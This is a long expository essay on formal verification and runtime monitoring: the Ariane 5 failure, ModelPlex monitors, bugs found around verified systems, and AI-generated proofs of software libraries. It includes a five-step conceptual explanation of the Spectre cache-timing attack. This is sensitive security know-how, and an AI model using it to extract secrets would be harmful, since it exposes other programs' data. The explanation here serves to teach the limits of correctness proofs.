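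The simulations of complete flights were another opportunity to catch the fault, but they replaced both inertial units with software models while using much of the rocket's other real equipment. The project had originally planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals. It dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units fully qualified by the supplier's tests. The artificial signals would also have been too imprecise to check navigation accuracy, and the units worked in one-millisecond steps while the simulator used six-millisecond steps. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it better to lose some accuracy than to leave out the units.

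As a result, no test included both the unit and the trajectory. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight, and it failed in the same way. Berry suspects that cost was the reason for skipping such tests. palm123 claims that CNES wanted to save 800,000 francs but gives no source for the figure. The board mentions only technical reasons.

### Code, specification or system engineering

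The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software. Jézéquel and Meyer blame reuse without a precise specification. They recommend "design by contract", in which each part of a program states the conditions its inputs must meet. A single line next to the faulty conversion could have required the horizontal bias to stay below a stated maximum. Testers could then have switched on automatic checks of this condition, and reviewers could have compared it with the new rocket's trajectory.

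Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for fighter aircraft, doubted that this would have been enough. Engineers who thought an overflow improbable might never have written the condition. Jézéquel and Meyer's own example lacks a lower limit, although a value below −32,768 would cause the same failure. The supplier's reviewers did not have the trajectory, and tests that did not use it would not have violated the condition. Leaving the check on in flight might also have made no difference, because a violation raises an exception and the unit shut down after any exception. Jézéquel replied that the paper was much less ambitious than Garlington assumed.

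Ladkin (1998) calls the failure a requirements error, because the requirements for Ariane 5 did not include the range that the old software assumed. He still partly blames the programming language. If the language had forced programmers to write "no handler" wherever they left an error unhandled, safety reviewers could have noticed those words, though he admits they might have skimmed over them.

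Le Lann goes further and argues that the programmers made no mistake. The range of the horizontal bias follows from the physics of the flight, so whoever specifies the whole system has to supply it. Even if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification, he writes, the flight would have failed in the same way. Verified programs have this limitation wherever they interact with unverified parts. His argument convincingly explains how the error survived, since nobody compared the unit's limit with the trajectory. It is less fair to the board, which recommended adding trajectory data to specifications and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives. Le Lann also gives too little weight to the code. If the check that protected the vertical bias had also been applied to the horizontal bias, it would have prevented the shutdown even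 if nobody had thought about Ariane 5's trajectory.

ESA could make its repairs without settling this argument. Engineers set the alignment function to stay off after lift-off, stopped exceptions from shutting down the processor, and made the unit hold its last valid values if the processor stopped anyway. They connected a real unit's processor to the flight simulator, and the project began recording the flight limits of all its existing onboard software. The second Ariane 5 flew on October 30, 1997. FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit* reported that the rocket's first-stage engine shut down slightly early.

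## ModelPlex: checking at run time that a proof still applies

On Ariane 5, nothing compared the flight with the conditions its software designers had assumed. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive such a comparison from a safety proof and run it while the system operates. A real machine can depart from its model when valves stick, wheels slip, or other drivers do things that nobody planned for. The proof covers the machine only as long as it does what the model allows.

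In Li and colleagues' formula, the assumption A is that the model fits the machine. ModelPlex turns this assumption into a few lines of arithmetic that a computer checks at every control step. The resulting guarantee covers only the current run, but it applies to the actual machine.

### A monitor and a fallback

A machine must also respond safely to the errors it detects, which Ariane's inertial units failed to do when they detected an error and shut down. Mitsch and Platzer therefore place their monitor in the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. It has one controller that does the everyday work and may be too new or too complex to verify, and a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A switch in front of the motors and valves passes on the first controller's commands until a check fails, then switches to the second controller. Engineers can therefore use an unverified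 controller as long as the check and the fallback are sound.

In the original Simplex design, the system switches controllers when a command arrives late or violates the controller's specification. Mitsch and Platzer object that this assumes the physical model is correct. If a car's brakes are weaker than the designers assumed, the car can crash even though both controllers issue only permissible commands. ModelPlex also checks whether the machine moves as the model predicts.

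A useful run-time check has to fail while the fallback still has time to act. For a water tank that must not overflow, a monitor that tests for overflow raises its alarm too late. Checking the invariant is also too late. The invariant is a condition that the proof shows to carry over from each step to the next, much like the certified region around the Hornet's trim point, and once it is false, the proof no longer covers the fallback.

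### Deriving the check from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer use the water tank as their main example. The water level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller reads the level and sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. They write the model as a hybrid program, which combines program steps with differential equations. In words, it runs as follows:

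1. Choose any flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε.
2. Start a stopwatch by setting t := 0.
3. Let the level change at the rate x′ = f, for at most ε seconds and without falling below empty.
4. Stop, or return to the first step.

The lower limit on the flow is −1 because the outgoing pipe can drain at most 1 liter per second. The room left in the tank is m − x, so (m − x)/ε is the fastest inflow that can't overfill it before the next reading. With a maximum of 10 liters, a level of 9 and readings every 2 seconds, the upper limit is 0.5 liters per second.

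The safety claim is that if the level starts between 0 and m, it stays there in every run. Engineers can prove this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, by showing that each repetition preserves the range. Because the program leaves the choice of flow open, a single proof covers every controller that stays within the limit.

The monitor has to answer a different question: given two successive readings, could the model have produced the second from the first? Mitsch and Platzer enter this in the theorem prover as a statement to prove, with symbols in place of the readings. The prover works through the program and the differential equation until only arithmetic remains. It can't prove the rest, because the answer depends on the readings, and these leftover conditions become the monitor. For the tank they are as follows, with a plus sign marking values from the second reading:

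−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0

The first line requires a permitted flow. The second requires the change in level to equal the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. The third requires that the controller ran on time and that the level never fell below zero. Suppose the level is 9 liters and the controller sets a flow of 0.25 liters per second. After 2 seconds the level should be 9.5 liters. If the sensor shows 9.7, the tank is still safe, but the level is 0.2 liters higher than the model allows, so the monitor raises an alarm.

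ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning before the system runs. During operation, the computer only inserts numbers into the formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. To guard against rounding errors, it represents each number as a range and accepts a condition only if it holds for the whole range. Mitsch and Platzer warn against writing such conditions by hand. An engineer might copy t := 0 from the program as t⁺ = 0, which would be wrong because the stopwatch has advanced by the second reading.

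### Model, controller and prediction monitors

These conditions form the *model monitor*, which runs at the start of each control cycle. Its theorem guarantees that the system is safe at the latest reading if engineers have proved the model safe, the system started in a state that the proof allows, and every pair of successive readings has passed. This holds because each pair matches a possible run of the model, these runs join into one long run, and the safety proof covers every run. Quantities that matter to the proof but that the model treats as constant must stay constant, while irrelevant ones, such as the water's temperature, may change.

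The *controller monitor* checks a command before it reaches the valve. In the tank example, it tests only the limits on the flow. If the invariant held before the decision and the command passes, the theorem establishes that the verified controller could have issued the same command, that the invariant still holds, and that the physical part of the model can continue from there. If the command fails, the switch discards it and uses the fallback's command.

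Neither check covers what the water does before the next reading, so Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*. The designers state how far the real machine may deviate from the model, and the monitor tests whether a deviation within that limit could break the invariant within ε seconds. In the example with 9 liters, suppose the level may rise up to 0.1 liters per second faster than the commanded flow would raise it. The highest safe command then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 liters per second. By the theorem, if a command passes and the deviation stays within its limit, the invariant holds until the next reading.

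Mitsch and Platzer state explicitly that this bound is indispensable, because no controller could guarantee safety if the real machine could deviate by any amount between readings. Without a bound, the monitors can still detect a mismatch at the next reading and start the fallback, but only as a best effort. The prediction monitor thus replaces the assumption that the model is exact with the assumption that it is wrong by no more than a stated amount. The new assumption is much easier to defend, though a breach of it is still detected only after it has happened.

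### Detecting ice and stopping on it

An invented example shows how much depends on the bound. A car travels at 20 m/s, and its designers have assumed that full braking slows it by 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

If we ignore reaction time, the verified controller may therefore wait until an obstacle is 40 m away before it brakes. But the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², so the car needs 80 m to stop.

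After 0.1 seconds of braking, the model predicts that the speed has dropped by 0.5 m/s. The measured drop is 0.25 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing. The car has covered 2 m and needs another 78 m to stop, but only 38 m remain. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40), or about 14 m/s.

A faster monitor would not have changed the outcome. The car's last chance to stop in time came 2 seconds before it braked, when it was still 80 m from the obstacle. Every reading during those 2 seconds passed, because the car was moving at constant speed and the readings gave no information about its brakes.

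A later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), proves two theorems about recovery that separate these cases. A bad command is recoverable because the switch can replace it before it has any physical effect. When the physics departs from the model, recovery is certain only if the fallback takes over where the departure begins and the machine follows the model from then on. The car meets neither condition, because the reading that reveals the ice comes after the ice has taken effect, and the road ahead is just as slippery.

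A prediction monitor could have prevented the collision, but only with a wide enough bound on deceleration. If the designers had allowed for any deceleration down to 2.5 m/s², the monitor would have made the car brake 80 m from the obstacle, but it would also have required that distance on dry roads. If they had allowed only for decelerations down to 4 m/s², the car would have braked at 50 m and hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The monitor's protection therefore depends on the worst case the designers chose in advance.

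### Published case studies

In the 2016 paper, Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for previously verified models. The table gives the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each controller monitor, and the time KeYmaera X took to derive it using the faster of two procedures.

| Model | Operators | Time to derive |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 78 | 3.3 s |
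| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | 108 | 23.4 s |
| Speed limits on a freeway | 163 | 2.1 s |

Any onboard computer can evaluate formulas of this size. Model monitors were harder to derive. KeYmaera X produced one only for the water tank, and an older prover needed a lot of manual work to produce others. The older prover's model monitor for the freeway system had 19,850 operators. The water tank, the simplest example, was also the only one with a prediction monitor, which is the check needed for the icy road.

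Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with a model monitor and a controller monitor, taking readings every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the level rose 0.05 units per second faster than the commanded flow would have raised it. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the command was permissible. The model monitor raised an alarm at 14 seconds, when the level was already 0.1 units too high in a tank with a maximum of 1. The fallback still prevented an overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

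These results are good evidence that a computer can derive correct monitors automatically. They are much weaker evidence about how the monitors would work on physical machines, since none of them ran on one.

### Sensor noise, hidden quantities and slow drift

The tank's model monitor requires the new level to equal the prediction exactly, which no real sensor would show. It also needs a reading of every quantity the model changes, and some, such as wheel slip, are hard to measure. If applied literally, the monitor would trigger the fallback almost constantly. The 2016 paper already allowed for tolerances, and the 2018 paper extended the theorems to noisy sensors and hidden quantities.

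The extended monitor accepts two readings if the model allows a transition between *some* true values within the sensors' stated error. It treats hidden quantities the same way, so a measured speed passes if some permitted amount of wheel slip would explain it. Because this check is lenient, the controller's commands must be safe for *every* true value within the error. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the check and this requirement together keep the system safe.

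Allowing for sensor error makes slow changes harder for a monitor to detect. Suppose the speed sensor in the icy car can be off by 0.15 m/s in either direction. The difference between two readings can then be off by 0.3 m/s, so a shortfall of 0.25 m/s may be noise. A monitor that compares each reading only with the one before could accept every reading until the crash. In general, if the sensor error is at most Δ, the true value can move away from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps without an alarm. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures another's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. After ten steps, the permitted drift is 2.2, more than four times the actual speed.

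Their remedy is a rolling estimate. The monitor keeps a lower and an upper bound for the true value, updates them using the model's predictions, and tightens them with each reading. It doesn't have to store earlier readings because the two bounds summarize them. In the example of the car on ice, the true shortfall after 0.3 seconds is 0.75 m/s. Even with the most misleading readings, the measured shortfall would be 0.45 m/s, which is more than noise can explain. The rolling estimate therefore detects the ice, but by then the car has traveled 6 m.

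The monitor's guarantee itself assumes that no sensor is ever off by more than its stated error. Mitsch and Platzer leave it to other software to find faulty sensors by combining readings from several sensors. Ice can break the assumption if a car measures its speed at the wheels, because a braked wheel may turn more slowly than the car is moving. If the measured speed happens to drop by the predicted 0.5 m/s, the monitor accepts the reading even though the car is sliding.

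Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors for three of their models in simulation. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, the train monitor raised false alarms on 2% of harmless steps, the tank monitor on 7%, and a monitor for avoiding collisions between aircraft on 19%, though this last figure comes from only five short runs. Of the steps the tank monitor passed, 6% contained disturbances it had missed. This is consistent with the theorem, because a disturbance small enough to be masked by the noise can be harmless if the controller keeps the required margin. False alarms are also a practical problem, because an aircraft that starts to circle at every fifth harmless reading will make little progress, and its operators may well switch the monitor off.

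Noise also makes the formulas longer. For the ground robot, a monitor that allowed for disturbed motors had 275 operators, while one that allowed for noisy sensors had 10,980 and took about half an hour to derive. Statistical alarms avoid this work by comparing new data with old, but they have no link to a safety proof.

### Monitors for driving software

Two recent studies apply the method to cars. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modeled a car that shares a single highway lane with another car. They proved that the modeled car never collides, however long the trip, provided that it reacts within a set time and can always brake with at least a minimum force. The reaction time and braking force may vary within these bounds during the trip, so the proof doesn't need an exact figure for the brakes. An icy road can still reduce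 the braking force below the minimum.

A neural network drives the car, and the derived conditions can constrain it in two ways. A monitor can replace each unsafe action with a fallback action. A shield can instead choose the network's most preferred action that meets the conditions, which interferes less with the driving. The shield does this only while the surroundings behave as the proof's model allows, because otherwise the proof covers no action.

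Prebet and colleagues examined two networks trained in the simulator supplied for the study and found that the simulator did not match the written specification. They tried to repair the mismatch but still found many situations in which the networks chose unsafe actions. The networks had learned to drive in the simulator, while the proof was about a different model. Monitoring on a real road would have to cope with conditions that neither model fully describes.

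*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) moves from toy controllers to Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real roads. The component Ishii studied steers the car along a series of target points. Its code is too complicated to prove correct directly, so Ishii proved a simpler model correct and hand-wrote a monitor to check whether the code's behavior stayed within that model. The car then drove 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in a simple simulator and a more detailed one. Ishii divided the recordings into more than 4,000 overlapping stretches, each ending at a target point.

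Every stretch that passed all the checks reached its target, at every tolerance tested. This result goes beyond the proof, which shows only that some series of commands would reach the target. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 84% of the stretches in the simple simulator passed and reached the target, as did 77% in the detailed one. About 1% were false alarms, in which the car broke a condition but still reached the target. Around a tenth began in states that the model does not cover, so the monitor could not evaluate them.

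The results depend heavily on the tolerance. At 0.05 m, the share that passed in the detailed simulator fell to 44%, and false alarms rose to about 4%. Looser speed limits also increased false alarms. Ishii found the best values by trying 42 combinations on the same recordings, so new routes might give less favorable figures. The analysis also left out drives that produced no recording because planning or control failed (7 in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one), which are the drives where a monitor would matter most. The monitor processed recordings only after the drives had ended, so the study tested detection but not recovery. Ishii left its use in a moving car for later work.

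### Monitors in safety arguments

A fallback deals with the next few seconds, but someone must also decide whether the system should keep operating when its safety claim has lost its basis. Manufacturers often set out these claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a runtime assumption monitor to individual claims. If the monitored condition fails, software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the event log. A second kind of monitor tracks a confidence score and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. Engineers then work out which other claims are affected and how much it would cost to renew the evidence.

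This approach would have been useful for the Ethan Allen, whose passenger limit stayed in force even though its canopy was changed twice. The approach is still mostly a design. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built the part that updates the argument when engineers repeat a verification before deployment, but not the part that responds to a running system.

The checklist in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* supplies the detail that such a monitor needs. For the icy car, it could read:

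| Item | Entry for the icy car |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s² |
| Signal | Speed, measured ten times a second |
| Threshold | Speed more than 0.3 m/s above the rolling prediction |
| Response and deadline | Full braking, begun at least 80 m from the obstacle |
| Authority | The brake computer acts at once, and the operator approves a return to normal speed |

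Filling in the deadline reveals the flaw before anyone drives the car. The signal appears only when the car brakes, and the controller doesn't brake until 40 m. The designers need an earlier signal, such as one from braking briefly while the road ahead is clear. If this shows that there is ice, the car can slow to 14 m/s, from which it can stop within 40 m even at 2.5 m/s².

An automatic system has to act first because people respond too slowly to prevent most collisions, but people are better placed to judge whether the cause has gone away and the machine may resume. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends watching for gradual trends, since a safety filter that intervenes more and more often can mean the safety margin is shrinking, even if every intervention succeeds.

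Designers need to choose the response as carefully as the threshold that triggers it. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car on an empty road, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step falls over, and one that is carrying a person may drop them. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes a first threshold, then halts and waits for someone to retrieve it when radiation passes a second. Halting keeps the robot from driving into a worse area, but leaves it in high radiation, where a person may have to fetch it.

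## Verified software and the parts its proofs take on trust

ModelPlex compares a car with its model while the car is driving, because the proof covers only the model. With software, engineers can prove things about the program itself. But a program needs a processor to run, and it usually also depends on an operating system, a disk and a network. The proof has to assume something about each of these, and about the tools that checked it.

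### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, give the example of a program that finds the whole-number square root r of a number n:

r² ≤ n < (r + 1)²

If n is 10, r must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The specification leaves the method to the programmer. A proof shows that the code returns the right r for every n. Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out in *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) that for a program that reads one megabyte of data, the number of possible inputs has more than a million digits.

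These proofs are too long to check by hand, so engineers write them in a proof assistant such as Coq, now called Rocq, whose core program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing a good job for AI, because the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter what produced it. Until recently, people wrote the proofs themselves, which was very expensive. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

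The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running program. It includes the specification, the proof tools, and the hardware, which must match the proof's model of what each instruction does. Most verified programs also need some unverified code, called a shim layer, to connect them to the operating system. In Li and colleagues' formula, the assumption A is that all of this is correct.

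### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this assumption holds. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to keep their copies consistent even when messages arrive late or not at all. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

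The study covered three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, ran the systems while deliberately disturbing the network and disk, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. In total they found 16 bugs:

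| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi assumed that one network read returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Proof tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example program repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang, and some also destroyed data. When Verdi saved a snapshot of its state, it erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost both. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer.

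One of the 11 bugs is hard to classify because the crash occurred in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, that function ran out of memory for its nested calls on the leading server and crashed. Whether the fault lies in the verified code or the runtime may not matter to an operator whose servers are crashing one after another. Fonseca and colleagues assign it to the shim layer's runtime because the function's logic was right and the proof did not consider memory use.

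A bug in IronFleet's build tool hid the fact that proofs were not being checked. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The verifier printed a summary showing no errors, followed by a message that the prover had died. The build tool stopped reading after the summary and built the program. In this state it would have accepted any program, including one that asserted something false.

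IronFleet's specification also omitted a requirement to filter out duplicate messages. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that acts on both copies might add 2 to a counter when the client asked for 1. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the proof still passed. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of correct behavior did not include filtering duplicates. They then added a comment to the code documenting this previously unwritten limit.

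### CompCert's unverified last stage

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into assembly code. It has a machine-checked guarantee that if it compiles a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source code does. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where this guarantee could break and where known bugs had occurred, both in CompCert and in two extended versions of it.

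They found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. Most of the bugs they did find were in the last stage, which prints the assembly code. Two were in the stage that reads C code, and a few were in the models of particular processors. They don't give a total. The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions in memory, and unverified code then expands some of them into longer sequences and prints everything as text. In one extended version, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit. The output was valid assembly code, so nothing rejected it. The compiler rarely uses "nand", and developers found the bug only when they compiled randomly generated programs.

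An error in a model of the Kalray KVX processor shows how a proof can succeed on a false premise. The processor has a special load instruction that returns 0 if the memory address is invalid, where a normal load would stop the program. The model applied this rule to every address outside the program's own blocks of memory. The real processor checks only whether the address is on a valid page, and pages are larger than these blocks. An address just past the end of a block is often on a valid page, so the load returns whatever is stored there. The proofs succeeded with the wrong model, and would have allowed the compiler to rely on a 0 that the processor did not supply. The developers corrected the model so that the result could be any value.

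Coq itself has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally use one to prove a false theorem without noticing. They also observe that academics worked hard on removing certain axioms and the tool that turns Coq code into an executable program, although neither had caused any of the known bugs and systematic tests of the printing code would have been more useful.

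### Checks that can't fail

Both of those studies found most of the bugs outside the specification. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) focused on the specifications themselves. They spent a year on a C library from Amazon Web Services that the company checks automatically whenever its code changes. The library came with 169 "unit proofs", each stating what may be assumed before one function runs and what must hold afterwards. A program called a bounded model checker then searches for a run, up to a fixed size, that meets the assumptions but violates a final condition. If it finds none, the check passes.

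Priya and colleagues adapted all 169 unit proofs to a second checker, SeaHorn, and 153 of them to a third tool that works differently. They report no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. One kind comes down to a pattern like this:

if a < b − 5 and a ≥ b + 5, then check that c > 0

If b is 10, a would have to be below 5 and at least 15. No run reaches the check on c, so no run can violate it, and the model checker reports success whatever the value of c. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. In the real case, a function swapped two entries in a queue, and its unit proof was supposed to confirm that the other entries had not changed, but someone had written "and" where the condition needed "or". The mistake had been there for at least two years. Amazon's coverage report, which lists the lines that a check executes, showed that the comparison never ran, but people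 seem to have overlooked it. Such reports also list many lines that are unreachable for harmless reasons.

SeaHorn now tests whether each final condition is reachable. Engineers can run a similar test by hand by replacing the condition with one that is always false. If the check still passes, it was never reaching the condition.

Other faulty checks did run but tested the wrong thing. One unit proof covered a function that multiplies two numbers and should report an error when the product is too large to store, but the proof tested whether the *sum* was too large. With a limit of 255, 100 × 100 is too large but 100 + 100 is not. To reduce computing time, the proof tried only zero and the largest possible number as the first factor, and for those two values the wrong test gives the right answer. Amazon corrected the condition, but verification replaces the library's multiplication function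 with one built into the model checker, so the corrected proof still tests none of the code that customers run.

The same kind of substitution hid a possible fault in a library function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros, because Amazon's checker had never examined the function itself. The function breaks a rule of the C language, and a compiler could make it return the wrong answer. Priya and colleagues don't know whether the fault has any effect in practice. After they reported another error, in the definition of a valid buffer, Amazon reviewed its unit proofs and fixed many similar problems.

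A specification can also contradict itself, which is worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin specify a number v that equals both 0 and 1, and report that most tools for one widely used method would mark it "100% proven". Trying to write a program that satisfies the specification would expose the problem, since no such program can exist, but some security certifications require only the specification. They also mention a textbook database of people that starts empty and requires every new person to have a father and a mother already on record, so nobody can ever be added.

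### seL4's list of assumptions and processor timing

The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proofs assume. The hardware must work as documented. The kernel's startup code, its few hundred lines of assembly code and its handling of the processor's caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off, trusted or restricted by hardware, because they could otherwise overwrite the kernel. This list is a written validity domain, which Ariane 5's inertial units lacked. An engineer putting seL4 in a drone can use it to identify the drone's network card as a device that writes directly to memory, and deal with that before the first flight.

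A written list of assumptions also helps when engineers combine verified parts. Heiser, the lead designer of the seL4 kernel, has argued that compiling it with the verified compiler CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof, because the two projects use different logics and may not make the same assumptions about the meaning of C. He considers it safer to use an ordinary compiler and then prove that its output matches the source code.

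The list also excludes leaks through timing from the proof that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another. In January 2018, researchers showed how serious such leaks could be when they published an attack called Spectre. It exploits the way that modern processors guess what a program will do next and work ahead:

1. A program checks that a requested position lies inside a table before it reads from it. The attacker asks for a position outside the table, where a secret is stored.
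2. While the processor waits for the data it needs for the check, it guesses that the position is allowed and reads the secret, say the number 65.
3. The program's next instruction uses that number to choose which part of memory to read, so the processor loads part 65 into its cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results of its guess. But part 65 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each part. Part 65 comes back much faster than the others, which reveals the secret.

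The program obeys its specification throughout the attack. The usual hardware model in correctness proofs runs instructions one after another and leaves out speculative execution, caches and timing, so the attack can't occur in it. Standard proof methods also compare programs only by their inputs and outputs. As Jaeger and Hardin explain, two sorting programs count as equal even if one takes far longer.

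Spectre showed that timing, which seL4's proofs exclude, gave attackers a practical way to steal data from ordinary computers, though it did not make any of seL4's theorems false. Users could at least find this gap on seL4's list of assumptions, whereas most software had no such list. The Amazon library uses special assembly code to defend against such attacks. One of the tools that Priya and colleagues used could not process this code, so they had to skip the unit proofs that involved it.

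### Proofs for 123 libraries

The cost of proofs fell sharply in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of random inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to some of its functions.

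Claude turned the fuzz tests into theorems that cover every input under 64 MB, whereas fuzzing shows only that a program did not crash on the inputs tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs concern compiled code for RISC-V processors, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base, and a bug like CompCert's "nand" could not be introduced after the proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude fixed some of the bugs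 before proving the code safe, and in those cases the guarantee applies only to the repaired version.

Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but nobody has to, because Rocq checks them. People do have to examine the specification and the model of the processor and operating system. It helps that "does not crash" is a simple property and much harder to misstate than the correct behavior of a queue. The price is that the theorem leaves out a lot:

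- **Other uses of the library.** A test program calls certain functions in a certain order. An application may call different ones, or pass them arguments that the test never uses.
- **Several threads.** The test programs do one thing at a time. In an application with two threads, one may release a piece of memory while the other is still reading it.
- **Large inputs.** A 32-bit signed integer can count to about 2.1 billion. If a library counts the bytes of its input with one, the count overflows at around 2 GB, which no input under 64 MB can reach.
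- **Other processors.** Most laptops and phones don't use RISC-V chips. The same library compiled for an x86 chip is a different series of instructions, and the proof does not cover it unless someone also shows that both versions behave alike.
- **Wrong answers.** A function that accepts an expired security certificate doesn't crash.

Engineers are working on some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the full run of a Linux program on an x86 processor, which is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. Most libraries have no standard that precise. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026)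 notes that logic errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect and often break implicit rules. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can cover them.

AI-written proofs also weaken Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance that a programmer is unlikely to exploit a bug in the proof checker by mistake. A model that tries millions of proof steps and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to find such a bug, or a contradiction in the specification, even by accident. Running the finished proofs through a second, independent checker would reduce the risk from checker bugs but not from contradictions in the specification.

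### Whether proofs only move the risk

Critics say that verification moves the risk into the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, largely accept this point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They write that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume.

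The bug studies support this, but they also show that verification reduces the risk as well as shifting it. Besides the three verified systems, Fonseca and colleagues examined 555 bug reports from one year of work on four unverified distributed systems. Twelve reports concerned protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite months of searching. They suggest that this is because a single mistake can cause a failure in ordinary code, while verified code can break a proved property only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or tools that hides it.

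They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have many more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017) also objected that verified software should be compared with software checked by other methods at the same cost. None of the three bug studies makes that comparison. Twenty person-years of testing would probably also have removed most of the bugs from 8,700 lines of C. The objection weakens as AI makes proofs cheaper, though AI also makes testing cheaper.

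The evidence for compilers is mixed. Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert has had "many orders of magnitude" fewer bugs than usual compilers. But when Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers with random programs, they found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. An equal share would have been about 30, so CompCert had a clear advantage, but only by a factor of about three, and that figure depends on how long they tested each compiler. The location of the bugs is better evidence for verification than their number, because both the early tests and the later review found CompCert's bugs in its unverified parts.

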